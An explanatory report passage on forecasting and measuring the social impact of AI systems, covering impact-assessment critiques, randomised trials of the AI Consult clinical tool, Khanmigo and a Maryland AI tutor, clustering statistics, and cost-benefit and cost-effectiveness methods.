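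In the design sessions, practitioners struggled to define a system's effects on anyone other than its direct users. In the housing example, they might think of the applicant and forget the landlord waiting for rent. Bogucka and colleagues also describe a study by Johnson and Heidari in which students played different roles in an organisation and tried three assessment templates. The choice of template affected which risks the students saw and whom they held responsible. Two equally careful teams could therefore forecast different effects for the same system because they used different templates.

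*Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI* (Skoric, Sileno and Ghebreab, 2024) finds no consensus on what makes a good assessment and proposes judging the process by its normative basis, rules, methods, involvement of affected people, and oversight. It draws on older kinds of assessment, including a framework for privacy assessments that rates the quality of the report separately from whether the assessment achieved its goals. The same separation would help with AI, since a clear and thorough report can contain a bad forecast.

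### Why forecasts fail

In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, described a dilemma about controlling it. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. During design, the company could reword the housing assistant's queries in an afternoon, but it wouldn't know that caseworkers would come to read them as signs of fraud. By the time it found out two years later, the office might have closed its phone line, leaving people more dependent on the assistant.

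Circumstances can also change after a system is released. A compliance expert in the template study described a national system for estimating different groups' chances of finding work. It became unusable during the COVID-19 pandemic, and its developers had not listed any such event among its limitations. General-purpose models are even harder to assess, because the developer has to forecast how people will use the model before forecasting the effects of that use.

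In 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact. Havrda and Rakova report that authors had to consider who might benefit, who might be disadvantaged, what would happen if the system failed, and whether the method exploited biases in the data. The organisers replaced the statement with a checklist the following year.

OpenAI's paper that year on GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, discussed the model's broader impact. The benefits it listed included completing code, helping with writing and answering questions. The harms included bias, energy use, and misuse such as phishing, misinformation and fraudulent essays. People have since used language models in all of the helpful and harmful ways it listed, so the researchers were good at predicting kinds of effect.

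OpenAI's researchers did not estimate how many people each effect would reach, which a developer would need to know to weigh the effects against each other. Their discussion also gave little warning that people would turn to chatbots for emotional support and that some would fear becoming dependent on them, as Anthropic's interviews later found. One famous paper cannot show how well the other authors did. But OpenAI's researchers probably had an easier task, because they had a working model to study, while many authors at such a conference present a method with no product planned.

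Forecasting is also difficult because developers are judging their own work. If a launch depends on the assessment, the team that wants to launch has a reason to find large benefits and small harms. Bogucka and colleagues note that people may be afraid to report negative impacts, which makes problems look smaller than they are. Skoric and colleagues warn that organisations may sideline results that don't suit their most powerful stakeholders.

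Developers know their system best and are the ones who can change it, so they are better placed than outsiders to write the forecast, but somebody with no stake in the launch should challenge it. Skoric and colleagues also mention a "no-go clause", under which an organisation must not build, buy or use a system if the assessment finds it too risky. Such a clause could also cover benefits, so that an organisation could not proceed with a system that has serious risks and no credible benefit. Outside auditors can later compare the forecast with what happened, using an audit such as the one Züger and colleagues designed for systems already in use.

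Developers also often claim benefits without considering what could be achieved without their system. Suppose the housing office gets 10,000 applications a year, of which 4,000 are incomplete. The company predicts that its assistant will reduce that to 1,500, so it claims 2,500 more complete applications and, at six weeks saved on each, 15,000 fewer weeks of waiting. But if the office could get down to 2,000 by shortening the form, the assistant would add only 500 complete applications and save 3,000 weeks. The claimed benefit would then be five times too large, even if the prediction of 1,500 were accurate.

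Some effects are concrete enough for a much better forecast. Stahl and colleagues cite Berk's study of a parole board that began using machine-learning predictions. Berk asked whether the predictions changed the proportion of prisoners released, the kinds of prisoners released, or arrests after release. Because the board adopted the system gradually, he could compare cases decided with and without the predictions.

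A developer can write down questions like these before release, along with the answers it expects. The company might predict a 70% chance that, a year after launch, at most 15% of applications will be incomplete, compared with 20% at a branch that only shortened its form. Anyone could then check whether the prediction came true. If the company made 20 such predictions at 70% and only eight came true instead of about 14, it would have good reason to trust its next forecast less.

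### The value of thinking it through

Stahl and colleagues reply to much of this criticism by arguing that assessments are more about starting a process of reflection than predicting consequences precisely. That reflection should lead to acceptable, desirable and sustainable results. The housing company might get every number wrong and still improve its assistant, because listing the affected people reminded it that charities help with many of the forms and also need a way to use the system.

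This is a reasonable defence, and it fits Collingridge's dilemma, since developers reflect during design, when the system is still easy to change. Participants in the template study wanted to use the form to guide design as well as to show compliance before launch. But the defence is still a claim about results, which companies could test by recording what they changed because of each assessment. If a company completed 30 assessments and changed nothing, either its first designs were already very good or the assessments led to little reflection.

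The defence also depends on developers thinking through the impacts themselves. Six participants in the template study wanted automated tools to help fill in the report. Language models can quickly suggest uses, harms and affected groups that a team has overlooked, which would help practitioners who struggle to see beyond direct users. But if the model writes the whole report and the team only approves it, the developers may finish the assessment without having considered the people their system could affect.

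Stahl and colleagues also acknowledge the danger that companies will use assessments for "ethics washing", displaying concern to avoid regulation and scrutiny. Defending assessments as a way to reflect, rather than to predict, makes this easier, because nobody can show that a company reflected badly. This defence also limits what a company can claim. If the housing company says its assessment was never meant to predict the assistant's effects, it can't also cite that assessment as evidence that applicants will be better off.

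## How can developers find out whether a system improves people's lives?

A forecast of a system's benefits is a guess until someone checks it against what happens. After its assistant launches, the housing office can easily count incomplete applications, but it will have more trouble working out how much of any change the assistant caused and whether applicants are better off. Researchers have tried to answer such questions for AI tools in clinics, schools and universities. Some tools that gave good answers did little for the patients or students they were meant to help.

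### Four levels of evaluation

The Agency Fund's *Rethinking AI Evaluation for the Social Sector* explains that engineers usually use "evaluation" to mean quick tests of a model's answers, while development economists use it to mean long field studies. The Agency Fund supports nonprofits that build AI tools, and its four-level framework, introduced earlier, includes both kinds of evaluation. The table applies the four levels to the crop-advice chatbot.

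| Level | Question | What the company could measure | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Does the model give the desired responses? | Share of answers that agronomists judge correct | Farmers can't phrase their questions, or never open the app |
| Product | Does the product lead to meaningful interactions? | Farmers who ask about a real problem and get a usable answer | They enjoy the chat and plant as before |
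| User | Does it improve what users think, feel and do? | Planting dates, seed bought | The new seed does no better in local soil |
| Impact | Does access improve people's lives? | Harvests compared with the counterfactual | A good average hides farmers who lost |

Each level tests a further part of the theory of change, and the share of people who can still benefit shrinks at each step. Suppose that half of all farmers ask the chatbot a question, 90% of those get a sound answer, 40% of those act on it, and half of those who act harvest more. Only 9% of farmers benefit. Raising the model's accuracy from 90% to 99% would increase that to 9.9%, while persuading twice as many farmers to act on sound answers would increase it to 18%. A company that tests only its model, even with simulated conversations, would probably work on accuracy.

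Evaluators can also waste an impact study by running it before the product works. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) describes a study in two high-poverty US school districts where pupils hardly used the AI tutor. The lead researcher, Robinson, said this didn't mean AI tutoring fails: "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out."

### What chance assignment does

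Let Y(1) be a person's outcome with the system and Y(0) the same person's outcome without it. The system's effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), and its average causal effect is the average of this difference over everyone:

average effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

A farmer either had the chatbot this season or didn't, so nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. In an invented example, we can list both, in tonnes per hectare.

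| Farmer | Y(0), without the chatbot | Y(1), with it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 2.8 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| C | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| D | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.3 |

The average effect is 0.2. Now suppose that only A and B, who have better land and own phones, sign up. The users harvest 3.0 on average and the non-users 1.5, so the company sees a difference of 1.5. It consists of two parts:

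observed difference = average effect on users + (users' average Y(0) − non-users' average Y(0))

Here that is 0.1 + 1.4. Almost the whole difference existed before anyone opened the app, and economists call this part selection bias.

If the company instead draws two of the four farmers by lot, there are six possible pairs. The differences it might see are 1.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.0 and −1.1, which average 0.2. A lottery has no tendency to pick farmers who would have done well anyway, so the selection bias is zero on average. With only four farmers, a single draw can still give a badly wrong estimate, so trials need many people and researchers report a range around their estimate.

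In a recent study of a maths tutor called Goblins, middle-school students in Arizona who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less or not at all. But as Barshay (2026) points out in *Same researcher, opposite results*, the heavier users may have been more motivated, and might have scored higher than the others even without the tutor. Assigning access by lottery removes this weakness.

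### AI Consult: fewer errors in the notes

The most closely studied AI system in routine care is AI Consult, a tool used by Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for fewer years than doctors and treat everything from fevers to high blood pressure. AI Consult checks their work during the visit. When a clinician finishes part of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The model returns a green light for no concerns, a yellow light for advice the clinician can choose to read, or a red light for a warning the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

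Penda reached this design by trial and error. In an earlier version, clinicians had to click a button to ask for feedback, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. When Penda tested the automatic version, red alerts appeared too often for missing details of a patient's history, so Penda relaxed the threshold before clinicians learned to ignore the alerts.

Staff from Penda and OpenAI then compared 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians, some with the tool and some without. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) had independent doctors look for errors in the written records.

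| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avert one error |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11.3 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

Every clinician who answered a survey said the tool had improved the care they gave, but follow-up calls with patients did not clearly show a benefit. Among patients whose clinician had the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

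The table helps explain this. If 13.9 visits avert one treatment error and that is a 13% reduction, the doctors must have found treatment errors in roughly 55% of visits without the tool. Yet only about 4% of those patients reported that they still felt unwell. Many of the errors evidently did little harm within the follow-up period, so preventing some of them could not help many patients in that time.

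The doctors were also judging written notes, so a clinician who asked the right questions but wrote little down could appear to have made an error. In that case, a tool that prompts for missing details would fix the record without changing the care. The largest reduction in errors was in history-taking, where this is most likely. Korom and colleagues also had AI models grade the visits. GPT-4.1's grades showed a 22% fall in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the doctors' grades, so a developer who relied on the model would have reported a much larger improvement.

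### The 2026 trial

A larger research team then tested the tool's effect on patients' health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a cluster-randomised trial with 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to have AI Consult and 51 to use the same record system without it, and counted each patient in their clinician's group. They randomised clinicians rather than individual patients because a clinician who had just seen the tool's advice could not forget it for the next patient.

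The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Callers contacted them after three and 14 days, and neither patients nor callers knew who had the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or death. A panel of Kenyan family doctors decided which cases counted as treatment failures.

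The results fit the four levels closely:

| Level | Result |
|---|---|
| Model | The panel judged 92% of 1,000 red alerts definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree |
| Product | Advice appeared automatically; the median visit took 11 minutes in both groups |
| User | After red alerts, clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%; their notes and written treatment plans improved |
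| Impact | Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without; after adjustment, no significant difference |

Clinicians with the tool wrote clearly better notes. In 2,000 visits that the panel reviewed, they had about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis, and they had similar advantages in writing complete notes and appropriate treatment plans. But Agweyu and colleagues found no clear change in what clinicians prescribed to patients with fever. Among patients with a temperature of at least 38°C, 76% got antibiotics when the clinician had the tool and 79% when the clinician didn't, though these groups were small.

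Much of the shortfall arose from how clinicians responded to the advice. The panel thought 72% of their decisions about whether to follow a red alert were unjustified. There was also little room for improvement, since treatment met the trial's definition of success for 98% of patients in the control group. Penda already audits its clinicians and gives them feedback, so the tool might help more in clinics with weaker supervision, which the trial didn't include.

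### Why the raw and adjusted results differ

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool and 94 of 4,654 without it, so the odds of failure (failures divided by non-failures) were about 8% higher with the tool. Yet the trial's main result is an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, which means 23% lower odds with the tool.

The adjusted figure accounts for which clinic and clinician treated each patient. With about six clinicians per clinic, chance left the two groups of patients unevenly spread across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics because their patients are sicker or live in worse conditions, the raw totals mix the effect of the clinic with the effect of the tool.

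Two invented clinics show how this can reverse a result:

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic, but looks harmful in the combined totals because most of the patients treated with it came from the clinic with sicker patients. This is called Simpson's paradox. The trial's statistical model largely removes the problem by giving each clinic and each clinician a separate baseline. The separate baselines also stop one clinician with many patients and many failures from dominating the result.

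Agweyu and colleagues don't explain why the raw and adjusted figures differ, but differences between clinics and clinicians are the most likely reason. They planned the adjustment as part of the design, so the adjusted ratio is the better estimate. It is still not good evidence of a benefit, because its 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.55 to 1.08. The tool's effect could range from preventing 13 failures per 1,000 patients to causing one, with a best estimate of five prevented.

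A non-significant result therefore doesn't show that there was no effect. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, or an odds ratio of about 0.5. Their interval makes an effect that large unlikely, but a moderate benefit is still possible and could matter across hundreds of thousands of visits a year.

### What clustering costs

Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, because they share that clinician's habits. Each additional patient of the same clinician therefore adds less information than a patient of a new one. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

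design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the average number of patients per clinician. The intraclass correlation r is 0 if patients of the same clinician have outcomes no more alike than patients of different clinicians, and 1 if all patients of the same clinician have identical outcomes. Dividing the number of patients by the design effect gives the number of independent patients who would provide the same precision.

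The trial analysed 9,347 patients of 103 clinicians, or about 91 each. If r were 0.01, the design effect would be 1 + 90 × 0.01 = 1.9, and the 9,347 patients would be equivalent to about 4,900 independent ones. The researchers planned for a design effect of 1.5, which implies an r of about 0.006 and the equivalent of about 6,200 independent patients. Even a correlation too small to notice in daily practice can therefore reduce a trial's effective sample by a third or a half.

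Recruiting more clinicians increases the effective sample more than adding patients per clinician. With r at 0.01, doubling the number of clinicians would double the effective sample to about 9,800, while doubling each clinician's patients would raise it only to about 6,700. With 103 clinicians, the effective sample could not exceed 10,300, however many patients each one saw.

Smaller effects need far larger trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in failures from 2% to 1.5%, a trial would need about 21,600 independent patients, or some 41,000 with a design effect of 1.9. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths, the outcomes that matter most, would take more than 100,000 patients. They decided against extending the trial. Data from one clinic network may therefore never be enough to prove that a tool prevents or causes a rare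 disaster.

### Khanmigo in Tennessee

Trials in education face similar problems, but researchers can often see in more detail how people use the system. Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers online lessons and exercises, launched an AI tutor called Khanmigo in 2023. It answers students' questions with hints and further questions instead of solutions. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested Khanmigo for two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee.

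The students were behind in mathematics and already attended small remedial sessions. Within each school, one or two of the three grades were randomly assigned to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in those sessions. This produced 53 clusters, 28 with the programme and 25 without. The other grades carried on as usual, which in 14 of the 18 schools included using other maths software.

Researchers usually report such results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out scores are. A gain of 0.1 SD would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Students in the Khanmigo grades gained about 0.06 SD more per school year than the control group. The estimate was 0.02 in the first year, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.08 in the second, when students practised more.

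These figures include everyone in the sample, even students who had left the remedial programme because they had improved. Oreopoulos and Low also estimate an effect of 0.14 standard deviations for a full year of participation. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, prefers this number and thinks the smaller ones understate the result.

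The researchers calculated the 0.14 figure by dividing the effect on all the students by the share still taking part, which was 61%. Khan describes it as the gain among students who stayed in the programme for the whole second year, but the researchers didn't compare only those students, because that would have biased the result. Students leave when they catch up, so a successful programme loses its best performers, and the Khanmigo students who remained had lower starting scores than the control students who remained. Dividing avoids that bias, but it assumes that students stop benefiting when they leave. If they keep some of the benefit, 0.14 is too high.

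Both numbers are useful. A district deciding whether to buy the programme needs the effect on everyone assigned to it, because some of its students will leave too. A teacher who wants to know how a year of steady practice might affect one student would look at the larger number.

Neither number isolates the AI tutor. The Khanmigo grades also got Khan Academy's exercises, matched to each student's level, and their gains per hour of practice were close to earlier estimates for the same exercises without AI. Records from the second year suggest why:

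- 96% of students messaged Khanmigo at least once, but the typical student did so on only a third of the days they practised.
- The typical student messaged it in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.
- Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the rest were bare answers, clicks on suggested prompts, or replies such as "idk".

The trial gives a developer good evidence for the package as a whole, but little for the tutor, its most advertised part. Researchers would need a third group that used Khan Academy without the tutor to measure what the tutor adds.

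### A tutor that lowered grades

The University of Maryland built an AI study assistant and planned to offer it to all 40,000 of its students. According to Barshay, the provost asked the education researcher Jing Liu to test it first. In autumn 2025, 15 of 30 instructors, chosen at random within groups of the same or similar courses, added the assistant to their courses, and the other 15 did not.

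In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) followed 2,379 undergraduates to study an AI tutor that used GPT-4o and drew on materials each instructor selected. Where they could compare sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. Across all the courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 standard deviations, but this was less certain. Grades fell more than twice as much for first-generation students, whose parents did not go to university, as for other students.

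Participation in online course activities, such as discussions, assignments and quizzes, fell by 0.90 standard deviations. The students seem to have replaced some of their coursework with questions to the assistant. About 74% of their requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and 0.7% were for feedback on their own work. A usage dashboard would have shown students getting answers, but not the discussions they had skipped.

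The result calls for some caution because only thirty instructors took part, and Liu and colleagues could not hide from them which group they were in. Instructors normally set the grades, so knowing their group could have affected the grades they gave. If missed quizzes count towards a grade, grades may also have fallen partly because students lost marks for participation, not because they understood less. Still, the university tested its own product and published an unwelcome result before giving the assistant to everyone.

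Shorter experiments can produce different results. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), 334 university students prepared for an exam with prize money at stake. Those with an AI tutor scored 0.23 SD higher than those with only a textbook, and students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to read on their own first. One possible reason for the difference is that students preparing for one exam for prize money have little else to neglect, while over a semester a tutor can displace many other ways of learning.

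### What 52 studies add up to

No single trial can settle whether AI tutors help. In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford published a broader review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*. For the latest update, they screened 868 new papers, identified 201 as randomised trials or quasi-experiments, and accepted 32 as strong causal evidence. Another 20 from an earlier review brought the total to 52 studies. They stopped collecting papers in June 2026, so the review doesn't include the Khanmigo or Maryland trials.

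Walker and colleagues find that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work. Neither use reliably improves learning. In one experiment, programmers at a US university did better on tasks with an AI assistant, but not when they repeated the tasks alone about a week later. In a larger experiment, 770 Taiwanese high-school students used the same AI tutor for five months. Those whose practice problems adapted to their behaviour scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on an unaided exam than those who got a fixed sequence of problems.

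Students also often like AI tools that don't teach them more. Several experiments found that students had better experiences or lighter workloads but learned no more. Developers could easily miss this if they rely on satisfaction surveys or test students who can still use the tool.

The collection has large gaps. Most of the new studies took place in universities, and at least three had fewer than 25 participants. Follow-up tests typically came within about a week, so nobody knows whether gains last. Most of the papers are preprints. Results conflict even on basic design choices. Turkish students learned more from a tutor that withheld answers than from an ordinary chatbot, but American college students learned more when a chatbot gave the answer and an explanation at once. The Khanmigo and Maryland trials are consistent with these mixed results, and they add scarce evidence from ordinary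 courses over whole terms.

### Are trials too slow for AI?

Many developers object that a trial takes months or years, by which time the model it tested is out of date. They also can't afford a new trial for every version. AI Consult ran on GPT-4o, and much stronger models were available by the time the results appeared. Agweyu and colleagues call their result a benchmark for its time, not a fixed estimate of what such tools can do.

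IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* acknowledges the problem and suggests running fewer trials at better times. A developer first makes sure that the model and product work and that users have begun to change their behaviour. Next, it runs one impact evaluation, comparing users with a group that doesn't have the product. It then improves the product with A/B tests, using quick measures that predicted the final outcome in the evaluation. When the users, the product or the alternatives have changed enough, it runs another full evaluation.

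The main risk is choosing quick measures that don't track real outcomes. The AI Consult trial found a clear improvement in notes but no clear improvement in health, even though better notes had seemed a sensible stand-in for better health. IDinsight therefore wants developers to check these measures against real outcomes during the full evaluation. A/B tests also compare versions only with each other. If a new version of the Maryland assistant raised grades by 0.1 SD over the old one, it would do better in the test but still leave students worse off than with no assistant.

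J-PAL's case for trials helps to answer the objection, though it doesn't address speed directly. It argues that data on engagement and technical performance can't show whether lives improve, and that randomised evaluations can also reveal who misses out and any unintended effects. It points to laptops in classrooms and improved cookstoves, earlier technologies that disappointed when their promoters overlooked how people would use them. IDinsight and J-PAL both specialise in evaluation, so they have a stake in this argument, but the trials above support it.

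The findings most useful to a developer had little to do with the model's age. AI Consult's red alerts were already mostly sound, so a better model could do little to make clinicians act on them. Khanmigo's students didn't ask for help, so better answers wouldn't have helped them. When Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically in January 2026, Oreopoulos and Low found no change in how often students wrote to it. Khan Academy has since redesigned the tutor more thoroughly, and that version needs its own test.

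Trials can also be faster than people expect. AI Consult's researchers enrolled all their patients in 12 weeks, and the Maryland trial took a semester. The journal accepted the AI Consult paper almost 11 months after the last patient enrolled, but a developer can act on its own results without waiting for a journal. Some effects take longer to appear, though. The Khanmigo trial showed almost no effect after a year.

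The objection is weak for a product that already has millions of users, and strongest for one that still changes every month, because a trial would measure a version that is about to be replaced. A product that its developer considers stable enough to sell to a school district can probably be tested there too.

### When less than a trial is enough

When nobody can randomise access to a system, researchers can run a quasi-experiment, which uses differences in access that they didn't create. One such method is difference-in-differences, which the first crop-advice example used when it subtracted the rise in yields among similar farmers without the chatbot from the rise among those with it. The method assumes that yields in the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the chatbot. This is more believable if they changed by similar amounts in earlier years, which evaluators can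 check.

Quasi-experiments are useful when a system reaches everyone at once, as ChatGPT did, and its release can't be randomised. One study in the Stanford review compared maths problems that students could easily paste into a chatbot with problems based on graphs, which they couldn't. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time practising the text problems and did worse on them, relative to the graph problems, in supervised tests. Gradual adoption also allows a quasi-experiment, as with the parole board that brought in predictions case by case. In the Goblins study, by contrast, teachers and students largely chose how much to use the tool, so heavier and lighter users differed from the start.

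A quick product test is enough when it measures the benefit itself. If the housing office wants more people to send complete applications, it can show half of the applicants a reworded question and learn within weeks whether it helps. Quick tests are also enough for small changes that are easy to reverse. They are not enough when the benefit comes long after the click that the test records, or when using the product may replace something better.

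A few systems need no control group, because it is already clear what would have happened without them. If an app reads printed letters aloud to a blind man who lives alone and had no other way to read them, developers only need to check that he now understands them.

Even a good trial can miss a system's effects on people who don't use it. Suppose a company randomly gives half of a town's jobseekers an AI tool that writes better applications, and they get more interviews than the other half. If employers hold the same number of interviews as before, the gain came entirely at the expense of people without the tool, and giving it to everyone would help nobody. In the notation above, one person's Y(0) depends on who else has the system. To detect this, researchers would have to randomise whole towns and compare total employment. That takes many towns, and because outcomes within a town are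 correlated, it yields far less information than randomising the same number of jobseekers individually.

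## How can benefits be weighed against costs?

After a good trial of an AI tool, a health ministry still has to decide whether to spend its money on the tool or on more nurses. Economists have two standard methods for such decisions. In cost-effectiveness analysis, an assessor divides a project's cost by a benefit measured in non-money units, which gives a figure such as dollars per infection prevented. In cost-benefit analysis, the assessor puts a money value on the benefits and subtracts the costs.

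The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), which its departments must follow when they propose significant spending, recommends cost-benefit analysis for comparing shortlisted options, and cost-effectiveness analysis when the benefits can't be expressed in money. A ministry can use cost-effectiveness analysis to choose between two tools that prevent infections, but it needs a unit that measures both kinds of benefit to choose between those tools and a safer road.

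### Money, healthy years and satisfied years

| Unit | What one unit means | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A dollar that people would pay for a benefit, or accept to go without it | Depends on how much money people have |
| Healthy life year | One person living for a year in full health | Omits benefits other than health |
| Life-satisfaction year, or WELLBY | One person rating their life one point higher, on a scale from 0 to 10, for a year | People may use the scale differently |

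Health economists adjust years of life for their quality. If a year in moderate pain counts as 0.7 of a healthy year, a tool that spares 100 patients that pain for two years adds the equivalent of 100 × 2 × 0.3 = 60 healthy years. Troublingly, the same adjustment values an extra year of life less for someone with a permanent disability than for a healthy person.

*The WELLBY well-being valuation method in the United Kingdom*, from the OECD, describes a measure that covers anything that changes how people rate their lives, including loneliness and unemployment. A companion chatbot that raised 1,000 people's ratings by 0.2 points for a year would produce 200 WELLBYs. The UK Treasury's 2021 well-being guidance values each WELLBY at about £13,000 in 2019 prices, so the benefit would be about £2.6 million. If those users also exercised less and became less healthy, the chatbot could show a loss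 in healthy years despite the gain in WELLBYs.

### The basic sum

For one year, the calculation is

net benefit = N × u × e × v − C − H

Here N is the number of people the system reaches, u is the share who use it, and e is the average effect per user, compared with what would have happened otherwise. v is the value of one unit of that effect, C is the running costs, and H is the harm to other people, measured in the same unit as the benefits and costs.

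Suppose the crop-advice chatbot reaches 100,000 farmers and 30% of them use it. Each user harvests 0.2 tonnes more, and each extra tonne is worth $200 to the farmer after paying for extra seed and fertiliser. The benefit is 100,000 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 200 = $1.2 million. If the chatbot costs $500,000 to run and the extra fertiliser does $100,000 of damage to neighbours' wells, the net benefit is $600,000.

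People often quote a benefit-cost ratio instead of the net benefit, but the ratio is easier to manipulate. It is 2.0 ($1.2 million ÷ $0.6 million) if an assessor counts the damaged wells as a cost, and 2.2 ($1.1 million ÷ $0.5 million) if the assessor subtracts the damage from the benefits. The net benefit is $600,000 either way.

The Green Book also asks officials to calculate "switching values", which show how far an assumption would have to change before a project stopped being worthwhile. If costs and harms stayed the same, the share of farmers using the chatbot could fall from 30% to 15% before the net benefit reached zero. If only 18% of farmers used it in a pilot, the company would know it had little room for error.

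For a system that lasts several years, officials add up the yearly results and include the cost of building and retiring it. They discount later amounts because people generally prefer benefits sooner. At a rate of 3% a year, $600,000 in five years counts as 600,000 ÷ 1.03<sup>5</sup>, or about $518,000 today. Officials must also correct for optimism by raising their estimates of costs and lowering their estimates of benefits. Developers who assess their own products have at least as much reason to do this.

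The result depends on whose gains and losses the assessor includes. The Green Book defines social value as value to residents of the United Kingdom. An official who applied that definition strictly to an AI system would leave out harm to people abroad who labelled its training data.

### Eight dollars per treatment failure averted

Agweyu and colleagues report that running the model in the Kenyan trial of AI Consult cost an average of $0.04 per patient, or $40 per 1,000 patients. Their best estimate is that it prevented five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, which gives a rough cost of $8 per failure prevented.

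But the plausible effects range from 13 fewer failures to one more, and the cost per failure averted rises steeply as the effect approaches zero, where the cost is undefined. Net benefit is easier to interpret across the whole range, but calculating it requires a dollar value for each failure averted. The last column uses an invented value of $50.

| Effect per 1,000 patients | Model cost per failure averted | Net benefit per 1,000 patients |
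|---|---|---|
| 13 fewer failures | About $3 | $610 |
| 5 fewer | $8 | $210 |
| 1 fewer | $40 | $10 |
| 1 more | No failures averted | −$90 |

A price of $8 per treatment failure avoided doesn't show whether the tool is good value, because a failure could be a return visit for the same cough or a death. Before comparing the tool with a vaccine, the ministry would need to know how much healthy life is lost to an average failure. If the loss is 0.01 of a healthy year, or just under four days, the tool costs $800 per healthy year gained, but if it is 0.001, the tool costs $8,000.

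The four cents covers only the use of the model. It excludes building the tool into the records system, training staff, monitoring the advice and clinicians' time. Visits were slightly longer with the tool. If a clinical officer cost $3 an hour, one extra minute per visit would add five cents, more than the cost of the model itself, and would raise the cost per failure averted to $18. Hosting can also be expensive for a small clinic. Penda Health and its software supplier offer outsiders a demonstration copy for a monthly hosting fee of up to $500, which would cover the model's use with 12,500 patients.

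The tool may also save money, since spending on antibiotics was about $0.15 lower per patient with it, a difference nearly four times the model's cost. If that saving is real and the other costs are small, the tool could pay for itself without preventing any failures. But Agweyu and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the main results, looked at several kinds of medicine, and did not correct for the number of comparisons. They caution that the tool may not save money when its total cost of ownership is included.

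In *AI for health*, Rethink Priorities' exploratory estimates of the cost-effectiveness of AI health organisations differed by a factor of more than 1,000. When estimates vary this much, a funder may gain more from ruling out the weakest projects than from refining its estimate for any one of them.

### What a larger trial would be worth

Treatment failures are rare in primary care, so a trial would need about 139,000 people to settle the question, according to Michigan Public (2026), a US radio network. Whether to fund such a trial depends on how likely it is to change a decision and how many patients that decision affects.

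Suppose the ministry thinks there is a 75% chance that the tool prevents seven failures per 1,000 patients and a 25% chance that it causes one. On average, it would still prevent five. The ministry values each averted failure at $20 and expects full costs of $60 per 1,000 patients.

- If it introduces the tool now, the expected net benefit is 5 × 20 − 60 = $40 per 1,000 patients.
- If a perfect trial came first, the ministry would introduce the tool only if it worked. The expected net benefit would be 0.75 × (7 × 20 − 60) = $60.

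The trial is therefore worth $20 per 1,000 future patients, before subtracting its own cost. If following up each participant cost $10, a trial of 139,000 people would cost $1.39 million and pay for itself only if the decision affected at least about 70 million visits. One clinic network could not justify that, but several national health systems sharing the cost might. A trial would be worth more if it could also detect rare deaths, and less if the model became obsolete before the results arrived.

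### What generative AI is worth to its users

Trials can't cover everything people do with ChatGPT, so some economists ask users what it is worth to them. In *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025) estimated that Americans gained about $97 billion in "consumer surplus" from generative AI in 2024. Consumer surplus is the difference between the maximum people would pay for something and what they actually pay. They compared this with the roughly $7 billion that OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google earned from generative AI in the United States that year (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *The consumer surplus from AI*, 2025).

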